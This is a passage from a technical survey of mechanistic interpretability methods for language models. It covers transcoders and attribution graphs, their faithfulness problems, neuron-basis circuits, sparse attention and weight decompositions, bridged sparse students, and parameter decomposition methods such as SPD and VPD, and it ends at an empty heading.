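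The replacement score is a more useful figure. It is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's words through the graph rather than from error terms. On one example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders. Despite its name, the score does not measure how well the replacement model works by itself. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classifies it as a measure of reconstruction and uses "replacement" only for comparisons of the whole modified model with the original, such as KL divergence.

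### Interventions on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues treated the graphs as hypotheses and tested them by changing features' contributions inside the original model. For the prompt "36+59=", Haiku's graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The size path still worked, and the new last digit is what 9 + 9 would give. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

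They also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, they switched off features one at a time and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence that the graphs predicted. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the two effects had similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

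These checks are weaker than they look. The researchers also held attention fixed in the original model, which they point out almost guarantees that a feature's direct effects will match the graph, so the indirect effects are the real test. In the case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to change the answer. The results support the broad outline of a graph much better than its individual links.

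### What the graphs leave out

Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so nobody can trace them back further. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

Larger models and newer methods still leave sizeable errors. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Their method chooses the 360 strongest features for each token across all layers, instead of a fixed 10 in each layer. It left 27.1% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained, against 27.6% for the fixed allocation. In layers 15 to 19, the fixed allocation left more than 40% unexplained, and the new method lowered this by at most 1.6 percentage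 points.

The graphs also don't explain why attention links one token to another. Haiku predicts "Sally" after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt". When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, the graph shows information moving from the chosen option to the answer, but not how the model identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs are essentially useless in many such cases. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that a model trained further to have sparse attention has far fewer attention links to explain.

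### Shortcuts that sparsity rewards

Cross-layer features can also hide steps that the original model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder moved all the Copenhagen features to layer 1, which hid this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer account would be mechanistically unfaithful if the original model does rely on the interaction.

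*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests for the problem in a small network whose mechanism is known. The network computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true, where 1 means true and −1 means false. Its first layer has four units:

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

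The second layer adds up their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU. The result is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but no feature in the second layer was ever active. The first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's output directly. Such a table needs only one feature for each of the four inputs whose output is 1. For example, $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ equals 1 when $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs.

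The shortcut and the network respond differently to an intervention. Deleting the first layer's outputs before they reach the second layer makes the network always return 0, but the shortcut still gives the right answer because it never uses those outputs. The two can also disagree on inputs outside the distribution. With $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the network returns 1, but the four shortcut features sum to 0.

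The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because it grows less when an active feature writes to another layer than when a separate feature does. If a feature writes to two layers with strength 1 each, its joined output weights have length $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = 1.41$, while two separate features, one for each layer, would have a total length of 2. The tanh makes the increase even smaller for a feature that is already strongly active. Zhuo and colleagues instead fix the number of active features, so a feature counts once no matter how many layers it writes to.

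The evidence from real models is less direct. A cross-layer transcoder trained on GPT-2 Small had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while in separate transcoders they were spread evenly across layers. Zhuo and colleagues also found more features in the early layers than the difficulty of those layers would suggest, and an average of only 0.9 in the last layer.

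The two kinds of transcoder can also give conflicting explanations. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in a common software licence, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The cross-layer graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. Separate transcoders also showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling". The same features were active and had a similar effect in a made-up licence. This favours the second explanation, although nobody knows the model's true mechanism.

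One proposed remedy is to penalise the output weights for each layer separately. In the example above, the one-feature shortcut and the faithful two-feature solution would then both have a penalty of 2, so the penalty would no longer favour the shortcut, but it wouldn't favour the faithful solution either. Another remedy is to let features write only to the next few layers, which prevents long shortcuts but not short ones.

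Using a separate transcoder for each layer doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a layer that returns the absolute value of each of its inputs. When 5% of the training examples were copies of one point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learned a special feature for that point, although the original layer applies the same computation to every input. Sparsity again explains the difference, because the special feature replaces the three ordinary ones the point would otherwise need.

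Olah removed the memorised feature by adding a penalty on the difference between the two layers' slopes:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}(x) - J_{\text{TC}}(x)\|_F^2$$

Each $J$ contains one layer's slopes. A special feature makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs, which is inconsistent with the original's slopes. Olah presents this result as preliminary, and warns that a transcoder might learn to manipulate its slopes and that an exact match may be undesirable in a model with superposition.

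### Using the neurons directly

The case for transcoders assumes that a circuit made of the model's own neurons would be too large or too hard to read. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption about size. An MLP computes a list of neuron activations and then mixes them into its output. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had treated the individual numbers in that output as the neurons. Using the activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

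The rest of the gap came from how researchers chose the neurons. Arora and colleagues score each neuron by multiplying its activation by its effect on the answer, which they estimate with the model's non-linear steps held fixed. They then test the chosen neurons in the original model. On sentences where Llama 3.1 8B had to match a verb to its subject, about 200 neurons were almost perfectly sufficient and necessary for the behaviour, making the circuit as sparse as those made of autoencoder features.

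They also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, on the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For all but one of the groups, changing the activations changed the model's answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

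Earlier studies had found features more efficient than neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues examined how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A handful of transcoder features preserved most of the behaviour, while the same number of neurons preserved much less. But they ranked both features and neurons by how much their activations varied, and Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons by the size of their activations. Neither method selects the neurons that most affect the answer, so both comparisons may have underrated neurons.

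A circuit of neurons has no reconstruction error and needs no new training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. Some of what transcoders learn may already be in the neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* builds replacement models by keeping only the top few neurons in each MLP and adding simple corrections, and concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

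Neurons may still be harder to interpret. One in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In automated tests by Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer features were more interpretable than neurons selected by activation. The new results therefore weaken the argument that small circuits require a replacement model, but not the argument that a replacement model's features are easier to understand.

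## Sparse versions of trained transformers, from 2025

A transcoder gives a transformer's MLPs new units but leaves its attention unchanged. From 2025, researchers also tried to make the transformer's own parts sparse, so that each attention head links only a few tokens, or each unit has only a few nonzero weights. They used a trained dense model to produce a second, sparse transformer with roughly the same performance. Findings about the sparse model apply to the dense one only if both work in the same way, and the main methods differ in how far they ensure this.

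### Fine-tuning with fewer attention links

Draye, Lei and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned existing models to use as few attention links as possible. Ordinary attention never sets the strength of a link to exactly zero, so each token passes at least a little information to every later one. The researchers therefore put a gate on every link:

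$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the query vector of token $i$, $k_j$ is the key vector of token $j$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gate $A_{ij}$ is 1 with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ and 0 otherwise. If the dot product is 3, the gate opens 95% of the time, and if it is −5, less than 1% of the time. The model multiplies the usual strength of the link by $A_{ij}$, so a closed gate removes the link. The gates add no weights because they reuse the model's query and key vectors.

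Training minimises the expected number of open gates, provided that the model still predicts text well enough:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, CE is the cross-entropy loss and $\tau$ is a target set slightly above the original model's loss. To solve this, the researchers introduced a multiplier $\lambda$ and trained on

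$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_\theta \Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] + \lambda\,(\text{CE} - \tau)\Big]$$

Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the multiplier $\lambda$. While the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ falls and closing gates matters more relative to predicting text, but if the loss rises above the target, $\lambda$ rises and prediction takes priority again. This removes the need to guess a suitable penalty in advance. When one model's loss jumped after about 100,000 steps, the pressure to close gates eased until the model recovered.

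| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Links still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. GPT-2 processed 64 tokens at a time, so 0.22% of links is fewer than ten per head for the whole text. Fine-tuning on one H100 chip took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo-7B. In a preliminary test on longer texts, a version of Llama 3.2 1B with about 0.4% of its links active was as good as a dense version at finding a hidden item (91.9% against 91.8%).

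### Smaller circuits, but different ones

The sparse models also had smaller circuits. The researchers ranked attention heads by how much each affected the answer, then kept just enough of the top-ranked heads to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, while the sparse version needed 9. On the other tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name, circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. Part of the reduction in links is automatic because the sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer active links overall, so the reduction in heads is better evidence that the computation became simpler.

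Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to explain. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and examined which parts of attention carried each connection between features. On average, it took 16 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of a connection in the sparse model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The researchers could then trace which features made those five heads attend to "large", a step that attribution graphs normally leave out.

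The sparse circuits match the original ones more than chance would predict, but only partly. On two tasks, 40 to 50% of the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 were also among the most important in the original. How far this exceeds chance depends on how many heads were compared. Two random sets of 10 from GPT-2's 144 heads would share about 7% of their members, but two random sets of 61 would share about 42%. Individual links overlapped by 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% when heads were matched at random.

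Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models of about 416 million parameters. They found that exact claims about circuits can change with the level of detail used in the comparison and with the pruning threshold, even when coarser summaries stay the same.

The two models also differ in how much attention their heads give to the first token. In the later layers of the original GPT-2, heads give it much of their attention, probably because each head's attention weights must add up to one and placing them there is harmless. In the sparse model, attention to the first token is close to zero from the sixth layer on, presumably because the gates of a head that isn't needed can close.

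Draye and colleagues say they wanted the model to reorganise its computation, not preserve the original circuits, which they consider too spread out to interpret. This is reasonable if people then deploy the sparse model, since its circuits are the ones in use and its loss is only 0.02 to 0.04 higher. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain the original model. Training penalised KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which encourages similar outputs but doesn't require the two models to compute them in the same way.

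### Writing a matrix as two sparse ones

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original weights. Its method, SWD, builds on a technique for compressing networks and approximates a weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices. The rest of the model, including its non-linear functions, is unchanged.

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that connects a few inputs to a few outputs. For example, a unit might compute the activation $0.5h_3 - 0.2h_7$ from the input $h$, then add twice the activation to output 1 and subtract the activation from output 4. If $h_3 = 4$ and $h_7 = 5$, the activation is 1, so output 1 rises by 2 and output 4 falls by 1. The full output is the sum of all the units' contributions, so researchers can ablate one unit without disturbing the others in the same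 matrix.

To find the two matrices, SWD minimises the average error on a sample of the inputs that the matrix receives while the model processes text:

$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}_h\, \|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|A\|_0 + \|B\|_0 \le K$$

where $\|A\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in $A$, and $K$ is the total allowed. Finding the best solution is NP-hard, so the method improves $A$ and $B$ in turn. It needs little data because it doesn't have to learn the function from examples. It already has $W$, and uses the sample only to decide which errors matter.

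Yan and colleagues also tried a version that uses no data and makes $AB$ as close as possible to $W$. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, this version had a relative error in the weights of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to data. Yet the version fitted to data predicted text better, because its errors were mostly in input directions that ordinary text seldom uses. That could make it less reliable on inputs unlike the data it was fitted to. For inputs pointing in random directions, its squared error would average $0.415^2$, or about 17%, of the squared output, compared with 13% for the version without data.

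### Comparison with transcoders and VPD

Yan and colleagues first replaced a single MLP matrix in each of five models: GPT-2 Small, three sizes of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-27B. For comparison, they also replaced these matrices with transcoders and VPD, which learns to split weights into components and selects some of them for each input. The original VPD never reproduced the matrix well enough for a fair comparison, so they changed its training objective to match the matrix's outputs directly. The table shows the replacements they used to find circuits.

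| Model | Method | Tokens used | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | SWD | 16,384 | +0.0009 |
| GPT-2 Small | Transcoder, 3,072 features | 2.0 million | +0.0005 |
| GPT-2 Small | Modified VPD | 4.2 million | +0.0009 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWD | 2,048 | −0.0004 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Transcoder, 24,576 features | 134 million | +0.0004 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Modified VPD | 200 million | +0.0018 |

SWD clearly needs far less data. The tiny changes in loss are less informative, especially for the largest model, where replacing one of many matrices may do little harm whatever method is used. The researchers aimed to compare circuits only between replacements whose losses differed by at most 0.001, but the modified VPD did not meet this target on Qwen3.5-27B.

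They then ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task and counted how many connections the top units needed to preserve the behaviour. SWD needed fewer than the other methods on every model. In one test, GPT-2 had to continue a date range with a later year. A sparser version of SWD needed 12,303 connections to preserve the behaviour fully, while the transcoder needed 184,320. The sparser version increased the loss by 0.0083, so the two replacements in this comparison weren't equally accurate.

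Counting connections also favours SWD by design. Each transcoder feature connects to every input and output, giving it 3,840 connections for this matrix, so the transcoder's circuit has 48 features. An average unit in the sparser SWD has 768 connections, which is still far too many for a person to read one by one. If the units in SWD's circuit are of typical size, there are about 16 of them. By this estimate, SWD's advantage is about 3-fold in units and 5-fold in connections per unit.

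Yan and colleagues also rewrote the same GPT-2 matrix exactly as a product of two dense matrices, first using a standard decomposition and then random ones. These versions have no approximation error but needed more connections than SWD, so sparse factors contribute to SWD's advantage. The dense versions were competitive with SWD on some tasks when measured in units instead of connections.

In the other test, the researchers replaced a whole MLP instead of one matrix. This is fairer to transcoders, which people normally use for whole MLPs. When a transcoder replaces a single matrix, it has to approximate a linear map with non-linear features. On the whole MLP, results were mixed. SWD often needed fewer connections for a circuit whose removal would destroy the behaviour, but the transcoder was competitive on several comparisons of units and on how well the circuit worked alone.

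### How much of the original SWD preserves

When SWD replaces one matrix, every layer still computes nearly the same outputs from the same inputs, so the sparse version is mechanistically faithful at the level of layers. But the original model multiplies by $W$ in a single step and never computes the activations of the units between $A$ and $B$. Many different products $AB$ approximate $W$ about equally well, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units can depend on the sample of text, the starting point and the number of nonzero entries allowed.

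The units can still be useful for describing or changing the model. Of six important units in the circuit for later years, four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements in unrelated text, one to punctuation and one to species names. The researchers also used one unit to choose an edit to GPT-2's original weights. After "The opposite of up is", the edit raised the difference between the logits for "down" and "left" from 3.26 to 3.48 and hardly affected seven unrelated prompts. It had smaller side effects than edits based on a random unit or on a common fine-tuning method, but an edit calculated directly from the model's activations did better still. The researchers had screened many units and several prompts to find this example, so a typical unit might work less well.

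Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small is much harder, because the errors accumulate. With 26.8 million nonzero entries in place of about 85 million weights, the loss was 3.90. Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned the nonzero values, keeping the zeros fixed, and the loss fell to 3.44. This fine-tuning trained the model to predict real text rather than to match GPT-2's outputs, so it improved accuracy but could have moved the model further from GPT-2. Explanations of the fine-tuned version therefore need separate checks before anyone applies them to the original.

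For comparison, the researchers trained a sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights from scratch. It reached a loss of 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens, over a hundred times as many as the 20.6 million that SWD and the fine-tuning used. That smaller count excludes the text used to train GPT-2, which SWD started from, and the model trained from scratch was only partway through its planned training. The two models' circuits were similar in size on two tasks. On the other two, ablating the circuit reduced performance in the SWD model but did little or no harm in the model trained from scratch.

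### Training a sparse student alongside the dense model

That comparison model followed the training method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss.

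One of these circuits determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Other weights are harder to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that an automated method found readable descriptions for at most 20 to 30% of the influential nonzero weights in such models, compared with 0 to 3% in dense ones.

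A sparse model trained this way is a new model, not a version of an existing one. To connect it to a dense model, Gao and colleagues used what they call bridges to train the two models' activations to correspond. Before each attention block and each MLP, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. Both apply a linear map, after which the encoder keeps only the largest values.

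The sparse student learns from real text, as usual, but also from the dense teacher. One part of the loss measures how accurately the bridges translate the activations. Another tests hybrids of the two models:

$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, S_i(E_i(h_i))\big) + \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, T_i(D_i(s_i))\big)$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's prediction, $h_i$ and $s_i$ are the teacher's and student's activations at bridge $i$, and $E_i$ and $D_i$ are the encoder and decoder. $S_i$ and $T_i$ are the parts of the student and teacher after that bridge. In the first sum, the teacher computes the activations up to the bridge and the student does the remaining computation. The second sum reverses these roles. In both cases, the prediction should match the teacher's.

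This is a much stronger requirement than matching the final outputs, because the student's intermediate activations must also be usable by the teacher. But the student could still compute a layer's result differently from the teacher. The training also covers only hybrids that switch models once, while a four-layer transformer's eight blocks (four attention and four MLP) allow 256 combinations of sparse and dense blocks.

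### Carrying an edit across a bridge

Gao and colleagues used the bridges to test whether a readable quantity in the student has a counterpart in the teacher. They picked a channel (one of the numbers that a layer reads from the residual stream) and measured how its value differed between two prompts. They multiplied this difference by the channel's row in the decoder, scaled the result by a strength between 0 and 1, and added it to the teacher's activations. If the channel falls from 2 to −2, for example, the edit at strength 1 is −4 times its row.

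In the first case, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers set the student's channel for quotation mark type to the value it takes for a single mark, then transferred the change to a four-layer dense teacher. The teacher's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

In the second case, the teacher should predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. One of the student's channels was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. The researchers gave the teacher a prompt ending in `return True` and moved this channel towards its value for `while True`. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single quotation mark had in the first case. They describe this as consistent with a partial edit. The teacher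 may also store the information in directions that the channel doesn't capture.

These results are promising because editing the original dense model had the effect that the student's circuit suggested. They don't show that the rest of the circuit is the same in both models. The teacher might, for instance, work out the type of quotation mark without a separate neuron for detecting quotation marks. The researchers also made both edits at the last attention or MLP block, so they tested only a small part of the teacher's computation. They chose both channels by hand and call the work preliminary.

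A sparse model can also suggest weaknesses in dense models that it has no bridge to. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole context. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but in 100 tokens only 0.02. They therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A surrogate can thus lead to correct predictions about new inputs, although the dense models may make this mistake through a different mechanism.

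### The cost of weight sparsity

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered nonzero weights of a sparse model don't form such blocks. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, compared with about 60 trillion on its more flexible circuits. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They consider it infeasible to explain a whole frontier model this way, and suggest training a bridged student only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal.

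Gao and colleagues found that making a sparse model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same can make it both more capable and easier to interpret. But in November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. Fine-tuning attention links has worked on a model with 7 billion parameters, though it leaves the weights dense.

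Later work has made bridges easier to try. Drori published code that trains weight-sparse models about three times faster and includes bridges. Drori also found that circuits pruned from these models can be misleading. The *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625* release by asher577 contains a two-layer student, a small dense model trained on simple stories, and bridges between them. The student was trained on 3 billion tokens, and about 1.6% of its weights are nonzero. The release includes no tests of whether edits to the student carry over to the dense model.

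## Splitting a network's weights into components, from 2025

SWD writes a weight matrix as a sum of sparse units, but every unit runs on every input. From 2025, researchers looked for ways to split the trained weights into a sum of parts, only a few of which matter on any one input. For example, if one part closes brackets and another chooses pronouns, deleting the bracket part should leave the output unchanged on text without brackets. Unlike a transcoder, this approach doesn't replace any layer with a new kind of unit, because the parts add up to the original network. The surrogate for a given input is the original network with the unneeded parts deleted.

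### Choosing components by gradient

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all the weights as one long list $\theta$ and approximates it by a sum of components $P_c$, each a list of the same length. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network on $\kappa(x)$, the sum of the highest-ranked components. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

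$$\text{MSE}\Big(\theta, \sum_c P_c\Big), \qquad D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big), \qquad \sum_c s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The first makes the components add up to the original weights. The second makes the chosen components reproduce the network's output, where $D$ measures the difference. The third keeps the chosen components simple. Here $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component $c$ is chosen and 0 otherwise, and the $\lambda$s are the singular values of that component's matrix in layer $l$. These are mostly zero if the matrix has low rank.

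Braun and colleagues tested APD on tiny networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network compresses 40 inputs into 10 numbers and then reconstructs them, using a separate column of weights for each input. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as these columns but were 6.5% too short on average. Another network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of a second function.

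APD was impractical for larger networks. Every component is as big as the network, so 10,000 components need 10,000 times the memory. The user also has to guess how many components an input needs. Gradient estimates can be inaccurate too. A logistic unit whose inputs sum to 10 has a slope of about 0.00005, so the estimated effect of removing those inputs is a change of 0.0005 in its output, when the real change is 0.5.

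### Ablating the rest at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems with a method called SPD. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top$$

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the layer's input with $V_c^l$ and adds that multiple of $U_c^l$ to the output. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a subcomponent is defined by 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows, so SPD can separate mechanisms that use overlapping directions.

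Small trained networks replace the gradients. They predict each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c$, from 0 (not needed on this input) to 1 (fully needed). SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A fully needed subcomponent always keeps its full strength, while an unneeded one can end up anywhere between absent and fully present. The output should match the original network's in every case.

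A toy case shows why deleting all the unneeded parts together is not a sufficient test. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2, and a decomposition splits this weight into $A = 2$, $B = 2$ and $C = -2$. It labels only $A$ as needed for sentences about cats, and only $B$ for sentences about dogs. On a cat sentence, deleting both $B$ and $C$ changes nothing, because they cancel, so APD's output test would accept this decomposition. But deleting only $C$ leaves a weight of 4, and deleting only $B$ leaves 0. With random masks $m_B$ and $m_C$ on these two parts, the weight is $2 + 2(m_B - m_C)$, which is almost always wrong. The decomposition would have to label all three parts as needed to keep the output right. A single part equal to 2 gives the same output with only one needed part, and correctly describes the layer.

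SPD's training loss has four terms. One is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. Two measure how much the output changes under random masking, one with every matrix masked at once and the other with one matrix masked at a time. The last is $\sum_{l,c} |g_c^l|^p$. Without it, the method could label every subcomponent necessary. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's test networks and in two harder ones, and its components did not shrink.

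### First results on transformers

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to transformers. They let a subcomponent's importance at one token depend on the other tokens, since the same word can matter in one place and not in another. They first tested the method on a two-layer transformer that reads random tokens with a special marker inserted twice, and predicts the token that followed the first marker. SPD found the expected two steps, in which the token after the first marker attends back to it, and the second marker then attends to that token and copies its identity. Five of the six matrices they report on needed one subcomponent each, and the sixth needed 11.

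The decomposed model's outputs matched the original's almost perfectly, but its first-layer attention did not (the KL divergence was 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer). Some of this difference may come from tokens whose attention has no effect on the answer.

They also decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing one or two of the directions they found in the original model made it much less likely to name one athlete's sport correctly, with little effect on the other sentence. With so little data, a decomposition can produce a smaller circuit that the original model doesn't have, in components that the two sentences don't otherwise use. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by masking random subsets of the layers during training.

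### Ablating the worst combination

Random masks can miss errors that cancel on average. Suppose a decomposition wrongly labels 100 pairs of parts as unneeded, and in each pair one part adds 0.03 to the output and the other subtracts 0.03. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.12. Keeping every positive part and deleting every negative one shifts it by 3.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore search for the most damaging masks. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from the AI company Goodfire and its collaborators. It also adds a remainder $\Delta^l$ to each matrix, so that the parts add up exactly:

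$$W^l = \Delta^l + \sum_c U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top$$

The remainder always has an importance of 0, so it must be possible to delete it. The loss is a weighted sum of five terms. In the table, $f$ is the original network, $f_m$ is the network with masks $m$, $D$ is the KL divergence, $N$ is the number of weights and $n_c^l$ is the sum of $(g_c^l)^p$ over all tokens in a batch.

| Term | Formula | Purpose |
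|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | $D(f, f_m)$ with random $m$ | Output survives typical ablations |
| Adversarial reconstruction | $\max_m D(f, f_m)$ | Output survives the worst ablations |
| Importance | $\sum_{l,c} (g_c^l)^p$ | Few subcomponents needed per token |
| Frequency | $\sum_{l,c} (g_c^l)^p \log_2(1 + n_c^l)$ | Each subcomponent needed rarely |
| Remainder | $\frac{1}{N} \sum_l \lVert \Delta^l \rVert_F^2$ | Little left over in $\Delta^l$ |

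Gradient ascent on the random numbers $r_c$ approximates the maximum. The frequency term discourages subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. If one subcomponent is needed on 500 tokens in a batch, the term totals $500 \log_2 501 \approx 4{,}484$. Splitting it into two subcomponents needed on 250 tokens each lowers the total to about 3,986 and leaves the importance term unchanged.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version of the cat-and-dog decomposition, with a separate component for every training example and one more to make the components add up to the network's weights. It would reproduce every training output but reveal nothing about the network. Requiring the output to be preserved under any combination of deletions rules this out.

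### Decomposing a small language model

VPD split the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model into 38,912 subcomponents. The model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in these matrices. About 10,000 of the subcomponents were ever needed to a meaningful degree, and processing a token took 205 on average. The table shows the loss on new text and how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

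| Parts used (without the remainder) | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The needed subcomponents alone therefore perform like a model with much less training. Based on its published dimensions, the network that chooses them has about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times the number of weights it helps to explain.

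The decomposition is only partly robust to the adversary. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness, but not complete robustness, because inactive mechanisms add small amounts of noise that normally cancel, and a perfect adversary could delete only the noise of one sign, as in the example with 100 pairs. They do not know how much robustness is enough.

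### Comparison with transcoders

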